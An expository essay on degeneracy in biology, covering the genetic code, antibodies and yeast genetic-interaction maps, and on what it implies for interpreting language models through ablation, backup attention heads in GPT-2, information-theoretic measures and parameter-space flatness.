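# Degeneracy in biology as a precedent for explaining redundant computation in language models

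## What degeneracy is, and why language models raise the same problem

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function or yield the same output. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally gave this definition in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), and much later work starts from it. The word doesn't imply decay here, and *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) traces it to atomic physics. Two orbitals of the hydrogen atom are degenerate when an electron has the same energy in both, even though the orbitals have different shapes. A magnetic or electric field removes the degeneracy by separating the energies.

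Degeneracy complicates a common kind of experiment, in which researchers remove a part to find out what it does. If a different part can do the same job, the removal has little effect, and the missing part appears to do nothing. Geneticists know this problem from genes whose loss has no visible effect. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have the same problem when they switch off a component that demonstrably helps produce an answer and the model still gives that answer.

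Degeneracy means that different parts can perform the same function, whereas redundancy means that identical parts do, though authors often use one word for the other. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines has redundant propulsion, while one with sails and oars has degenerate propulsion. Either boat can lose a part and keep moving. But identical engines share their weaknesses, so bad fuel stops both, whereas a calm stops the sails but doesn't affect the oars. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (2022) gives the example of redundant computer storage, which keeps an identical copy of the data on a second disk.

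The converse of degeneracy is one part with several functions. Tieri and colleagues call this pluripotentiality, geneticists call it pleiotropy, and *Multistability and metastability*, a 2012 paper on coordination in the brain, calls it multifunctionality. Living systems usually show both at once, so stating what can replace what takes some care. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, a 2023 review, describes a cell with three adjustable parameters (I, II and III) and three properties (X, Y and Z). Property X depends on I alone, Z on I and II, and Y on all three. Several combinations of the parameters give the same Y, so those combinations are interchangeable with respect to Y. None of the three parameters is redundant, though, because each affects a different set of properties.

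### Codons, antibodies and hammer blows

Edelman and Gally supported their definition with a table of 22 levels of biological organisation at which degeneracy occurs, from the genetic code to communication between animals.

Cells build proteins by translating genetic text three letters at a time, and each triplet, or codon, specifies an amino acid. Four letters make 4³ = 64 possible codons, but human proteins contain only twenty amino acids, so several codons can specify the same one. *The pros and cons of degeneracy* (Goaillard and Dufour, 2014) gives the example of serine, which is encoded by every codon that begins with UC. A copying error in the third letter of such a codon leaves the protein unchanged.

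Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign molecules, called antigens, and structurally different antibodies can bind to the same antigen. Immunologists first used "degeneracy" to describe a related fact, that a single antigen activates many different families of T cells, each with its own receptor. One receptor can also bind many antigens. Tieri and colleagues argue that this is more or less necessary, because an immune system with a dedicated receptor for every possible antigen would need too much mass and energy and would respond too slowly.

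The movement example goes back to the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who asked skilled blacksmiths to hit the same point with a hammer repeatedly. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) recounts that the arm moved differently on every stroke while the point of impact stayed the same. The body has more joints and muscles than the task needs, so many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same blow.

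These cases differ in where the alternatives are found. Antibodies with different structures circulate in one body at the same time, while the blacksmith uses largely the same muscles in different patterns, one after another. The alternatives can also belong to different individuals. Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues define degeneracy in *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* as several sets of solutions that produce very similar performance. This definition covers two animals whose nerve cells produce the same rhythm with different settings. The same ambiguity arises with language models. Two components of one model may do the same job, or two separately trained models may reach the same answers by different means, and evidence for one possibility is not evidence for the other.

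### The same function under which conditions?

In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre (2010) specifies that degenerate components are effectively interchangeable under certain conditions and perform distinct functions under others, a qualification the short definition leaves out. One of his examples is a family of yeast genes for adhesins, proteins that normally play separate roles in development but can perform each other's functions when the cell makes them in altered amounts. Another is the breakdown of glucose, for which cells have two distinct chemical pathways. Either can substitute for the other if necessary, but their total effects on the cell differ.

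In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) use the point about conditions to distinguish degeneracy from related concepts. For two parts, A and B, and two conditions, their distinctions are as follows.

| Term | Under condition 1 | Under condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional plasticity (of A alone) | A does X | A does Y |
| Redundancy | A and B both do X | A and B both do Y |
| Partial redundancy | A and B can both do X | only A can do X |
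| Degeneracy | A and B both do X | A does Y, B does Z |

The three rows that concern both parts have essentially the same entry under condition 1, so anyone who observes A and B only under that condition cannot tell which relation holds between them. Even the serine codons differ once the conditions change. Changing the middle letter from C to A turns UCU into a codon for the amino acid tyrosine, but turns UCA into a signal to stop building the protein.

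Paclet and Duprat go further and view degeneracy as a relation between a system, an output, and a perturbation, meaning whatever the experimenter does to disturb the system. On this view, degeneracy is not a property of the system alone, as mass is. They compare it to solubility, which is a real property even though it exists only relative to a solvent.

Someone has to decide what counts as the same output. Two settings of a spinal circuit that bend the elbow by 43° and 47° may be equivalent if the question is roughly how far the arm bends, but they are not equivalent if the question is when the motor neurons fire. How much error to allow is a further choice, and it alone can change whether circuits count as equivalent. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that could still carry out a task in a network constrained by a connectome, a map of the connections between nerve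 cells. With a permitted error of 0.05, one circuit was the only certified minimum that the search found. When the permitted error was raised to 0.10, at least three different sets of 148 or 149 neurons passed.

We also have to decide how finely to describe the system. Paclet and Duprat discuss an illustration by Albantakis and colleagues in which four neurons feed into a fifth. In one version, each input is strong enough to make the fifth neuron fire on its own, and the inputs count as redundant. In the other, the inputs are weaker and unequal in strength, so only certain combinations make the neuron fire, and those combinations count as degenerate. The two versions differ only in the strength of the connections, so someone who counted only the cell bodies as "structure" would have to call the second case redundant too.

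The vocabulary is unsettled. Movement researchers have mostly used "redundancy" for what Bernstein saw. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, a 2020 paper, treats redundancy as the counterpart of efficiency. In this usage, being able to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, and lifting it with both is redundancy. None of these uses is wrong, but readers can't tell from the word "redundant" alone whether the parts are identical.

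### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Most current language models are transformers, which repeat the same few kinds of component in each layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers. It is tiny by present standards, and researchers understand how it works internally better than they do almost any other model.

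The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, or how much to "attend" to it, and adds a transformed mixture of the information from those positions to the current position's vector. The layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes the vector at each position separately.

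The running total is the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention step as

x ← x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

where x is the stream as the layer receives it and each h is the output of one head. The MLP block then adds its own term. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Under that formula the difference between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities. If "Mary" has a logit 3.56 above that of "John", it is e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable.

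Overlap is easy because all components add their outputs to one shared stream. Heads with quite different weights can therefore raise the same logit, and a later head receives a different input when an earlier one stops contributing. The design also doesn't assign a function to any particular head. Whitacre, drawing on Edelman and Gally, observes that human planners tend to give each component a single function and eliminate overlaps from the outset, so that cause and effect stay easy to follow. Engineers plan a transformer's layout in a similarly orderly way, with identically structured heads in each layer, but training determines what each head does.

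Researchers find out what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its output and seeing what changes. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They preferred to replace the output with its average over sentences of the same form but with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes the information about which name it is.

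In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect and replaces a component's output in one run with its output from the other. If the answer shifts, the component carried information about that difference. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen routes through the network. Path patching can separate a head's direct contribution to the logits from its contribution through other heads.

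Researchers use experiments of this kind to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. To check a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it. The circuit is faithful if what remains performs about as well as the whole model.

### Mary, John and the backup heads

The best-known circuit of this sort completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. It suits experimenters because the answer is a single token and the names are easy to swap. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*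 (2026), one of the recent papers that still use the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model. The gap presumably comes from the choice of sentences and what counts as a correct answer, so here too the output depends on the experimenter's decisions.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat. Others use that information to steer attention away from "John", and three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. There is good evidence that these three heads copy names. Path patching showed that they have the largest positive direct effect on the answer. When Wang and colleagues fed names through the part of each head that determines what it writes, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in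 over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name to the output, and they labelled the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found that the margin changed by 0.28 from an original 2.57. This change of about a tenth is twice the earlier proportion, but still small for the loss of the heads that normally write the answer.

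Wang and colleagues describe this as redundant behaviour, but only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both. One pays more attention to the first "John" and copies that, and one appears to track the subjects of clauses. These last four, at least, look degenerate in Whitacre's sense, because they do different work from the name movers in the intact model but the same work once the name movers are lost. It is unclear whether the four that resemble name movers are degenerate too. They have their own weights, so they are not structurally identical to the name movers, but no two heads in a trained model are likely to be. Paclet and Duprat raise the same problem for nervous systems, in which no two pools of motor neurons are identical. If any difference in structure were enough, nearly every overlap would count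 as degenerate and the term would be uninformative. To call the parts degenerate, we have to show that they behave differently under some condition that matters.

Ablation is itself a change of conditions, and in this example it altered the circuit it was supposed to reveal. The backups took on their role because the experimenters had removed the name movers. Gong and colleagues conclude that a circuit can describe the intact model faithfully but become incomplete under the intervention that tests it.

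The text that models produce raises a similar doubt. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and readers naturally assume that these steps are how the model reached the answer. One can test this by deleting or altering a step, and sometimes the answer stays the same. The model may not have used the step, or it may have used it but also been able to reach the answer from the other steps or by internal computation that never appears in the text. An unchanged answer is consistent with either possibility, so it doesn't establish whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced the answer.

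Removing a part may change little for several reasons. The part may do nothing in the situation tested, though this is false of the name movers. An identical part may have covered for the loss, or a different part may have already been doing the same work or taken it up only after the removal. The experimenter's tolerance may have been too loose to register a real change, or the part may matter only in situations that nobody tried. What the part does may also vary between individuals. Bernard imagines a drug that blocks one current in the nerve cells behind a rhythm. The rhythm weakens in some animals and does not change in others, and the average effect over the group hides the difference.

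Examining the intact system more closely does not help either. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match in their activity, in how sensitive the output is to them, and in the effect of removing each alone, which is zero for both. Any score based on those measurements must rate the two the same, because they differ only once the primary components are removed.

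Biologists have faced this difficulty for longer than language model researchers have, and they have developed ways to work around it. They measure how much the contributions of different parts overlap. They remove several parts together and compare the damage with what they would expect from removing each part alone. After a loss, they track the remaining parts to see whether they compensate. When a function has many solutions, they try to explain the whole range instead of one typical case. They also change the conditions to see whether parts that seemed equivalent remain so. Biologists developed these methods to study organisms, and each method relies on assumptions about organisms that may not hold for a trained network.

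## Measuring degeneracy and telling it apart from redundancy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed a way to calculate from a network's activity how much two parts overlap in what they do, and whether each also does something the other doesn't. The calculation uses only the relation between the state of each group of parts and the output, so it doesn't require comparing the parts' anatomy.

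### Entropy, mutual information and injected noise

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Mutual information (MI) is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

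MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O),

where H(X, O) is the entropy of the pair. If X and O both show the result of the same coin toss, each has 1 bit and so does the pair, which makes the MI 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two unrelated coins the pair has 2 bits and the MI is 0.

MI is symmetric, so a high value for a group of neurons and a muscle doesn't show that the neurons drive the muscle. As Paclet and Duprat point out, the influence could also run from sense organs in the muscle back to the neurons, or a third group could drive both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject uncorrelated random noise of fixed variance into one group of elements at a time and calculate MI on the perturbed system. Any trace of that noise in the output must have come through the group that received it. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, mention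 a more practical reason to perturb the system, which is that a simulated system with no variation of its own otherwise has zero MI.

In a language model, the logits for one token can't influence the heads that computed them, because the computation runs in one direction. But the prompt is a common cause of every head's activity and of the logits, so a head's activity may predict the answer even if no later component uses it. Injecting noise into the head would rule this out. The usual ablations would not be enough, because they fix the head's output at zero or at its average, and a constant output has no entropy and so no mutual information with anything.

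### Two formulas and a worked example

In the form in which Paclet and Duprat restate it, redundancy is

R = Σ MI(element; output) − MI(whole system; output).

This is the amount by which the elements' separate contributions add up to more than the whole system provides. Degeneracy compares groups of every size. For a system of n elements,

D = Σₖ [average MI(subset of k elements; output) − (k/n) MI(whole system; output)],

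where k runs from 1 to n. If information grew in proportion to the size of the group, half the elements would carry half of it and every term would be zero. D is positive when small groups carry more than their proportional share.

Consider four elements that hold two bits each. Every distinct bit is an independent fair coin, and the output reproduces all the distinct bits in the system. (To keep the arithmetic short, the example takes the bits as given and leaves out the injected noise.) The bits can be arranged in three ways:

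- With separate bits, the four elements hold eight different bits between them.
- With identical copies, all four elements hold the same two bits.
- In the ring, there are four bits, a, b, c and d, and the elements hold ab, bc, cd and da, so that neighbours share one bit.

Each element carries 2 bits about the output in every arrangement, so the individual values always add up to 8 bits. The whole system carries 8 bits in the first arrangement, 2 in the copies and 4 in the ring. In the table, each entry for k is the average mutual information between a group of k elements and the output, minus the group's proportional share of the whole system's mutual information.

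| | Separate bits | Identical copies | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| k = 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3.33 − 2 = 1.33 |
| k = 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| k = 4 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Degeneracy (D) | 0 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Redundancy (R) | 8 − 8 = 0 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

The ring has six possible pairs of elements. Each of the four pairs of neighbours holds three different bits, and each of the two pairs of opposite elements holds all four, so the average is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4)/6 = 3.33 bits.

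The ring illustrates degeneracy well because every bit survives the loss of any one element, yet no two elements are the same. It has the highest D, but the copies come close, although by the biologists' definition they should not be degenerate. Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system is not degenerate because the overlap within small groups of copies is proportional to the overlap in the whole. For exact copies this is not quite true. In a group of k copies, one supplies the information and the other k − 1 are surplus, so a pair has an overlap of 2 bits, whereas half of the whole system's overlap is 3 bits. This 1-bit difference is the table's entry for k = 2. In general, n copies of h bits give D = h(n − 1)/2, so adding copies raises D without limit. If we divide D by the information that the whole system carries, the copies score higher than the ring, at 1.5 against 0.83.

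The measure did better in simulations by Tononi and colleagues, where a fully interconnected network, in which all units influenced the output in the same way, had high overlap and low degeneracy. This is consistent with the example, because the network's degeneracy was low but not zero, and units that each receive their own noise are not exact copies of one another. Still, a positive D alone can't establish that a system is degenerate. One also has to look at R, and preferably at the separate terms for each k, which fall in a straight line from k = 1 for the copies but peak in the middle for the ring.

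According to Whitacre, degeneracy also rose with complexity in the same simulations. Complexity here is a measure that is high when the parts of a network are both specialised and integrated. It was low when the neurons fired independently or all fired together. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* instead defines degeneracy as the entropy of a system's beliefs about what caused its sensations, and redundancy as the complexity cost of forming those beliefs. Scores under these definitions are not comparable with D and R.

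Both D and R can also be negative. Suppose the output is a bit that records whether an even number of four independent one-bit elements are on. Any three elements carry no information about the output, but all four determine it. R is then 0 − 1 = −1, and D is −(0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = −1.5. Synergy is information that is available only from several elements together, and Paclet and Duprat note that R is redundancy minus synergy. An R of zero may mean that a system has neither or equal amounts of both.

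### Tests in Boolean networks

Kocaoglu and Alexander tried the degeneracy formula on random Boolean networks, which are simple models of gene regulation. Each gene is on or off, and a logical rule such as "G2 or G3" sets its next state. Each network had ten genes, five of which, picked at random, served as the output. They perturbed a gene by flipping its state with a probability of 0.25. They also damaged the networks by cutting the connections of more and more genes.

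At first, cutting connections appeared to increase degeneracy. Kocaoglu and Alexander suspected that genes left without connections were responsible, because such genes never change state in these networks, and a constant output counts as a robust one in the formula. To check, they gave every gene a 0.05 chance of flipping spontaneously. Degeneracy then fell as they cut more connections and was lowest when none remained. The formula therefore seems to work properly only when every element varies. In a language model, a component that stays constant over all the texts in an experiment would presumably distort the score in the same way.

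The terms of the formula were largest when about half of the genes were perturbed and the damage was slight, with cuts to about 10 per cent of the genes, or 20 per cent in a version with continuous gene activity. Kocaoglu and Alexander suggest that a few cuts expose alternative routes that are hidden while the main routes work, and that more cuts destroy both. This may explain the effect of the cuts, but the peak at half the genes needs less explanation, since the ring has the same peak without any damage. The results are also harder to interpret because the output genes belong to the network, so a perturbed gene is sometimes part of the output and shares information with it for that reason alone.

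The average scores were positive, but some individual networks had negative scores, and Kocaoglu and Alexander consider the biological meaning of a negative score unclear. Synergy is one likely source of these scores, because the logical rules included "exclusive or", the even-or-odd rule for two inputs. Kocaoglu and Alexander also perturbed only one random group in each random network and then averaged over a thousand networks. The averages describe a class of networks, whereas someone who studies a language model usually wants to know about one particular model.

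### What stands in the way for a large model

Networks in this work typically have ten genes. When Kocaoglu and Alexander tried 100, their entropy estimates stopped rising once they perturbed more than about 20 genes. A hundred genes that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 10³⁰, and a simulation needs at least that many steps to visit each state once. Even ten genes have 1,024 states, slightly more than the 990 steps they kept from each run, so the estimates for the larger groups of genes are probably rough.

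GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads. The 26 heads in the circuit for indirect objects alone form 67 million subsets. However, the formula uses only an average for each subset size, which a random sample of subsets can estimate. Entropy is harder to estimate because each head outputs a long list of real numbers, and entropy estimates quickly become unreliable as the lists get longer. There is a simple formula for entropy if the activity follows a bell curve, but a transformer's activity may not.

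Choosing which output to measure is another difficulty for language models, although Paclet and Duprat think the question hardly arises for an artificial network with identified output units. The work on "Mary" and "John" used only the difference between two logits, and heads that overlap completely on that difference may have separate effects on the rest of the vocabulary. Paclet and Duprat discuss a simulated spinal circuit in which the arm still moved smoothly without feedback from the tendons, but the muscles no longer showed the three-phase pattern of activity typical of fast movements. The tendon feedback is therefore necessary if the output is defined as that pattern, but not if it is defined as smooth movement.

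Paclet and Duprat propose to use this dependence by calculating D twice, once with muscle activity as the output and once with the movement, and treating the difference as the body's contribution. They expect D to be higher for the movement, because different forces can produce the same movement, and they would regard a lower value as an error. But the formula permits a lower value. In the system of identical copies, recording only one of the two output bits reduces D from 3 to 1.5, because a coarser output leaves less information for the elements to share.

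Deciding what counts as a structural difference is even harder, because the formula has no term for structure. Two heads with the same weights and two heads with unrelated weights get the same score if noise in them affects the output equally. Paclet and Duprat accept this and define both properties by function alone. Showing degeneracy in the biological sense therefore requires establishing the structural difference separately.

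The score also depends on how we divide the system into elements. If we merge opposite elements of the ring, ab with cd and bc with da, we get two elements that each hold all four bits. By this measure they are a pair of copies, with D = 2 and R = 4. If we merge neighbours instead, the two elements hold abc and cda, and the scores are D = 1 and R = 2, even though the system is the same. In a transformer, we could equally well choose single neurons, heads or whole layers as the elements.

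### Degeneracy in parameter space

Machine learning researchers often use "degeneracy" in another sense. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and each setting of them is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The network is degenerate in this sense if moving from its point in some directions doesn't change its behaviour. For example, a ReLU unit, a common type of artificial neuron, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so if we double the weights and bias that feed the unit and halve the weights that lead out of it, the network still computes the same function.

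Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, had studied such directions for years before Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues applied them to interpretability in *Using degeneracy in the loss landscape for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, take over the central tool of that work, the behavioural loss. It compares a network with altered parameters θ to the original network with parameters θ*, and ignores whether the answers are correct:

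L(θ) = average over inputs x of ½‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

The loss is zero at θ*, its lowest possible value, so its slope there is zero too. How fast behaviour changes nearby therefore depends on the curvature, described by the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). A small step changes the outputs most along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and hardly at all along those with eigenvalues near zero. Bushnaq and colleagues connected these flat directions to features of the network such as linear dependence between activations, and used them to look for a description of the network that doesn't depend on how its parameters are written down.

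Matveev and colleagues turn this into a number, the behavioural recovery rank. They start from a reference point, either all zeros or the parameters before training, and add back the part of the learned change that lies along the k steepest directions. The rank is the smallest k at which the network recovers a chosen level of performance.

Matveev and colleagues first trained small "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons to imitate a fixed "teacher" with 10. Each additional neuron added 21 parameters, but raised the rank by an average of 10.8 directions up to the teacher's width and only 1.7 beyond it. Most of the parameters in the extra neurons were therefore unnecessary for the function, at least at moderate tolerances. At tight tolerances, the rank did not clearly grow more slowly past the teacher's width. Three pruning methods, which delete weights or neurons, failed to find this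 surplus, and the number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow. The researchers did not retrain the pruned networks, though, and doing so might have reduced that number. They infer that the flat directions are not aligned with single weights or neurons, because one direction can involve all the hidden neurons. If that holds more widely, ablating one component at a time would also miss much of this kind of degeneracy.

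On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters as the hidden layers widened from 32 to 160 neurons, although it remained a small fraction of that number. Matveev and colleagues read this as a sign that wider networks gain directions that matter for behaviour. The evidence is weak, because they trained only one network per width, and the highest accuracy they required the partial networks to recover was 92 per cent, about what a simple linear classifier achieves. The rank also depends on how the parameters are written, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes which directions are steepest without changing the function.

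The number of test inputs also affects how many directions are flat, because the number of directions with any curvature can't exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. The widest MNIST network has 152,970 parameters, so with 10,000 images and ten outputs it must have at least 52,970 flat directions, whatever it has learned. GPT-2 small has more than 100 million parameters, so almost every direction would be flat if we used 100,000 sentences and took the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" as the only output.

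Neither kind of degeneracy implies the other. A ReLU unit may be the only route from input to output, so that removing it destroys the function, but its weights can still be rescaled without changing the output. The flat directions around one trained model don't show whether a separately trained model reaches the same answers by other means, or how many circuits researchers could find for one task. The Hessian describes only small changes to the intact model, so it can't show which heads would take over if others were removed.

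## Removing parts together: double knockouts and joint ablations

Removing two parts together can reveal that one substitutes for the other. Geneticists turned to double knockouts because so many single knockouts appeared to do nothing. Edelman and Gally reported in 2001 that up to 30 per cent of gene knockouts had little or no visible effect, and they cited a screen of more than 500 yeast genes in which fewer than half of the deletions impaired growth.

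According to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018), about 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 yeast genes are essential, meaning that the cell dies without them. Deleting any one of about 1,000 others slows growth, while deleting any one of the remaining 4,000 or so has no clear effect on growth under standard laboratory conditions. In human cells, only about 10 per cent of all genes are essential, or 20 per cent of the genes active in those cells.

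Fruit flies provide an early example of a second deletion revealing an effect that a single deletion does not. Fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them stick together, and Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell that relays signals. Flies that lack only one of them have nerve tracts that look normal, but flies that lack both have severe defects in the tracts that cross the midline of the nervous system. The two proteins are not copies of each other, so this is degeneracy rather than redundancy.

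MyoD and Myf5 are more alike. Both are proteins from the same family that switch on muscle genes, though Myf5 normally becomes active earlier in the mouse embryo. Mice lacking only one of them develop apparently normal muscle, but mice lacking both were born with no skeletal muscle and died soon afterwards. Geneticists later found that the original deletion of Myf5 had also disrupted a neighbouring gene, Mrf4, and that double knockouts form some skeletal muscle if Mrf4 still works. MyoD and Myf5 do compensate for each other, but the original experimenters missed that Mrf4 can partly replace them both, because they had unintentionally disabled all three genes.

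### How geneticists measure an interaction

If both single mutants are healthy and the double mutant dies, we need no formula to see that the mutations interact. Usually, though, each mutation does some harm by itself, so we need to know how much harm to expect from the two together. As Taylor, Siegel and Galitski explain in *Network motif analysis of a multi-mode genetic-interaction network* (2007), identifying a genetic interaction requires measuring four genotypes: the normal organism, the two single mutants, and the double mutant.

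For yeast the usual measurement is fitness, f, which is the growth of a strain relative to the normal strain. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate it from the size of colonies. The interaction between genes A and B is

ε = f_AB − f_A × f_B.

The product is the fitness we would expect if each mutation reduced growth by the same proportion whether or not the other was present. Suppose one mutant grows at 0.9 of the normal rate and the other at 0.8. The expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it actually grows at 0.50, then ε = −0.22 and the interaction is negative. If it grows at 0.80, the same rate as the slower single mutant, then ε = +0.08 and the interaction is positive. Synthetic lethality is the extreme negative case, in which two mutations that are not lethal individually kill the cell together, which would give ε = −0.72 in this example.

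### Interaction maps of yeast

Costanzo, Wallace and colleagues (2010) examined 5.4 million pairs of yeast genes. They produced interaction profiles, which list a gene's interactions with other genes, for about three-quarters of all yeast genes. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, extended this work to about 23 million double mutants and about 90 per cent of the genes.

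Both maps rely on an automated procedure called synthetic genetic array analysis. Robots cross a query strain, which carries one mutation, with an ordered array of strains that each carry a different mutation, and then select the offspring that inherited both mutations. Cells can't survive the deletion of an essential gene, so Costanzo and colleagues used temperature-sensitive versions of 868 essential genes and grew the cells at a temperature at which the gene still worked, but poorly. They made three maps, covering pairs of nonessential genes, pairs of essential genes, and mixed pairs.

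They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The average gene interacted negatively with about 100 genes, or 2 per cent of those tested against it, and positively with about 65. Most pairs therefore behave as the product rule predicts. According to Kuzmin and colleagues, about 10,000 of the negative interactions were synthetic lethal interactions between nonessential genes.

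A negative interaction between two genes doesn't by itself show that either can do the other's job. Costanzo and colleagues found negative interactions between 63 per cent of the gene pairs whose proteins belong to the same essential complex, a group of proteins that work as a unit. The mutations weakened these genes but didn't delete them. A cell can probably tolerate one weakened part in an essential complex but not two, even if neither part could replace the other. In nonessential complexes, where the genes could be deleted, the double mutant often grew about as well as the single mutants. A complex that has lost one part no longer works, so losing another makes little difference.

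A gene's whole interaction profile is more informative than any single interaction. Using only measurements of colony size, Costanzo and colleagues calculated the correlation between the profiles of each pair of genes and mapped genes with similar profiles close together. Genes with correlations above 0.4 tended to belong to the same complex or pathway. Groups with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 shared a broader process, such as DNA repair, and those with correlations of 0.05 to 0.2 shared a compartment of the cell.

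It also suggested functions for genes that nobody understood. One essential gene, which Costanzo and colleagues named IPA1, had a profile like those of the genes that trim the ends of messenger RNA, the working copies of genes. When they tested this, the IPA1 protein bound to two members of the trimming machinery, and extracts from IPA1 mutants trimmed RNA poorly. In another case, six little-known genes had similar profiles and interacted negatively with genes for making certain amino acids, which suggested that the six help the cell import those amino acids. Mutants took up less phenylalanine, one of those amino acids, and had a transporter protein in the wrong place.

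Researchers could profile attention heads in the same way, by recording how ablating each head changes the effect of ablating every other head, and then grouping heads with similar profiles. If a head's function is unknown, its resemblance to better-understood heads could suggest what it does. As with IPA1, this would only be a hypothesis until someone tested the head's function. Researchers would also have to vary the prompts, because two heads that never matter for the chosen task have identical, empty profiles.

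### Triple mutants

Double knockouts can still miss a substitute gene. If any one of three genes is enough for a function, deleting one or two of them has no visible effect. Costanzo and colleagues saw something like this in a large family of transporter genes, which had unusually few pairwise interactions even though its members overlap in function.

Kuzmin and colleagues tested triples by crossing 182 double mutants with an array of 1,182 strains chosen to represent the rest of the genome. They ran the same screens on the corresponding single mutants, since a triple mutant may grow badly just because two of its mutations interact. Their score subtracts what the pairs already explain:

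τ = f_ABC − f_A f_B f_C − ε_AB f_C − ε_AC f_B − ε_BC f_A.

Suppose that each single mutant has a fitness of 0.9, that A and B interact with ε = −0.11, and that the other two pairs don't interact. Multiplying the three single-mutant fitnesses predicts a fitness of 0.729 for the triple mutant. The interaction between A and B lowers this prediction by 0.11 × 0.9, to 0.63. If the triple mutant's actual fitness is 0.45, the remaining difference, τ = −0.18, is the effect that requires all three mutations.

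Among 195,666 triple mutants, Kuzmin and colleagues found 3,196 negative three-way interactions, compared with 9,363 negative interactions among 410,399 double mutants. About two-thirds of the three-way interactions made an existing pairwise interaction worse, and a third connected genes that had shown no pairwise interaction in the control screens. Three-way interactions were about 25 per cent weaker than pairwise ones. The researchers mostly chose genes without duplicates for the query pairs, so nearly identical copies are unlikely to explain most of the interactions.

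They estimate that yeast has about 100 times as many negative three-way interactions as pairwise ones, extrapolating from 151 of the double mutants. The estimate is high mainly because there are 2,000 times as many possible triples as pairs, although each triple is somewhat less likely to interact. Judging from one double mutant they checked in detail, the false negative rate was about 40 per cent and the false positive rate about 20 per cent.

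Essential genes make up about a fifth of the yeast genome, but Kuzmin and colleagues calculate that a viable minimal genome would need more than 70 per cent of the genes once pairwise interactions are included. With three-way interactions, the number needed for healthy growth may approach the full set. Similarly, a circuit that includes only the heads that do damage when ablated alone could be missing heads that matter only when ablated together.

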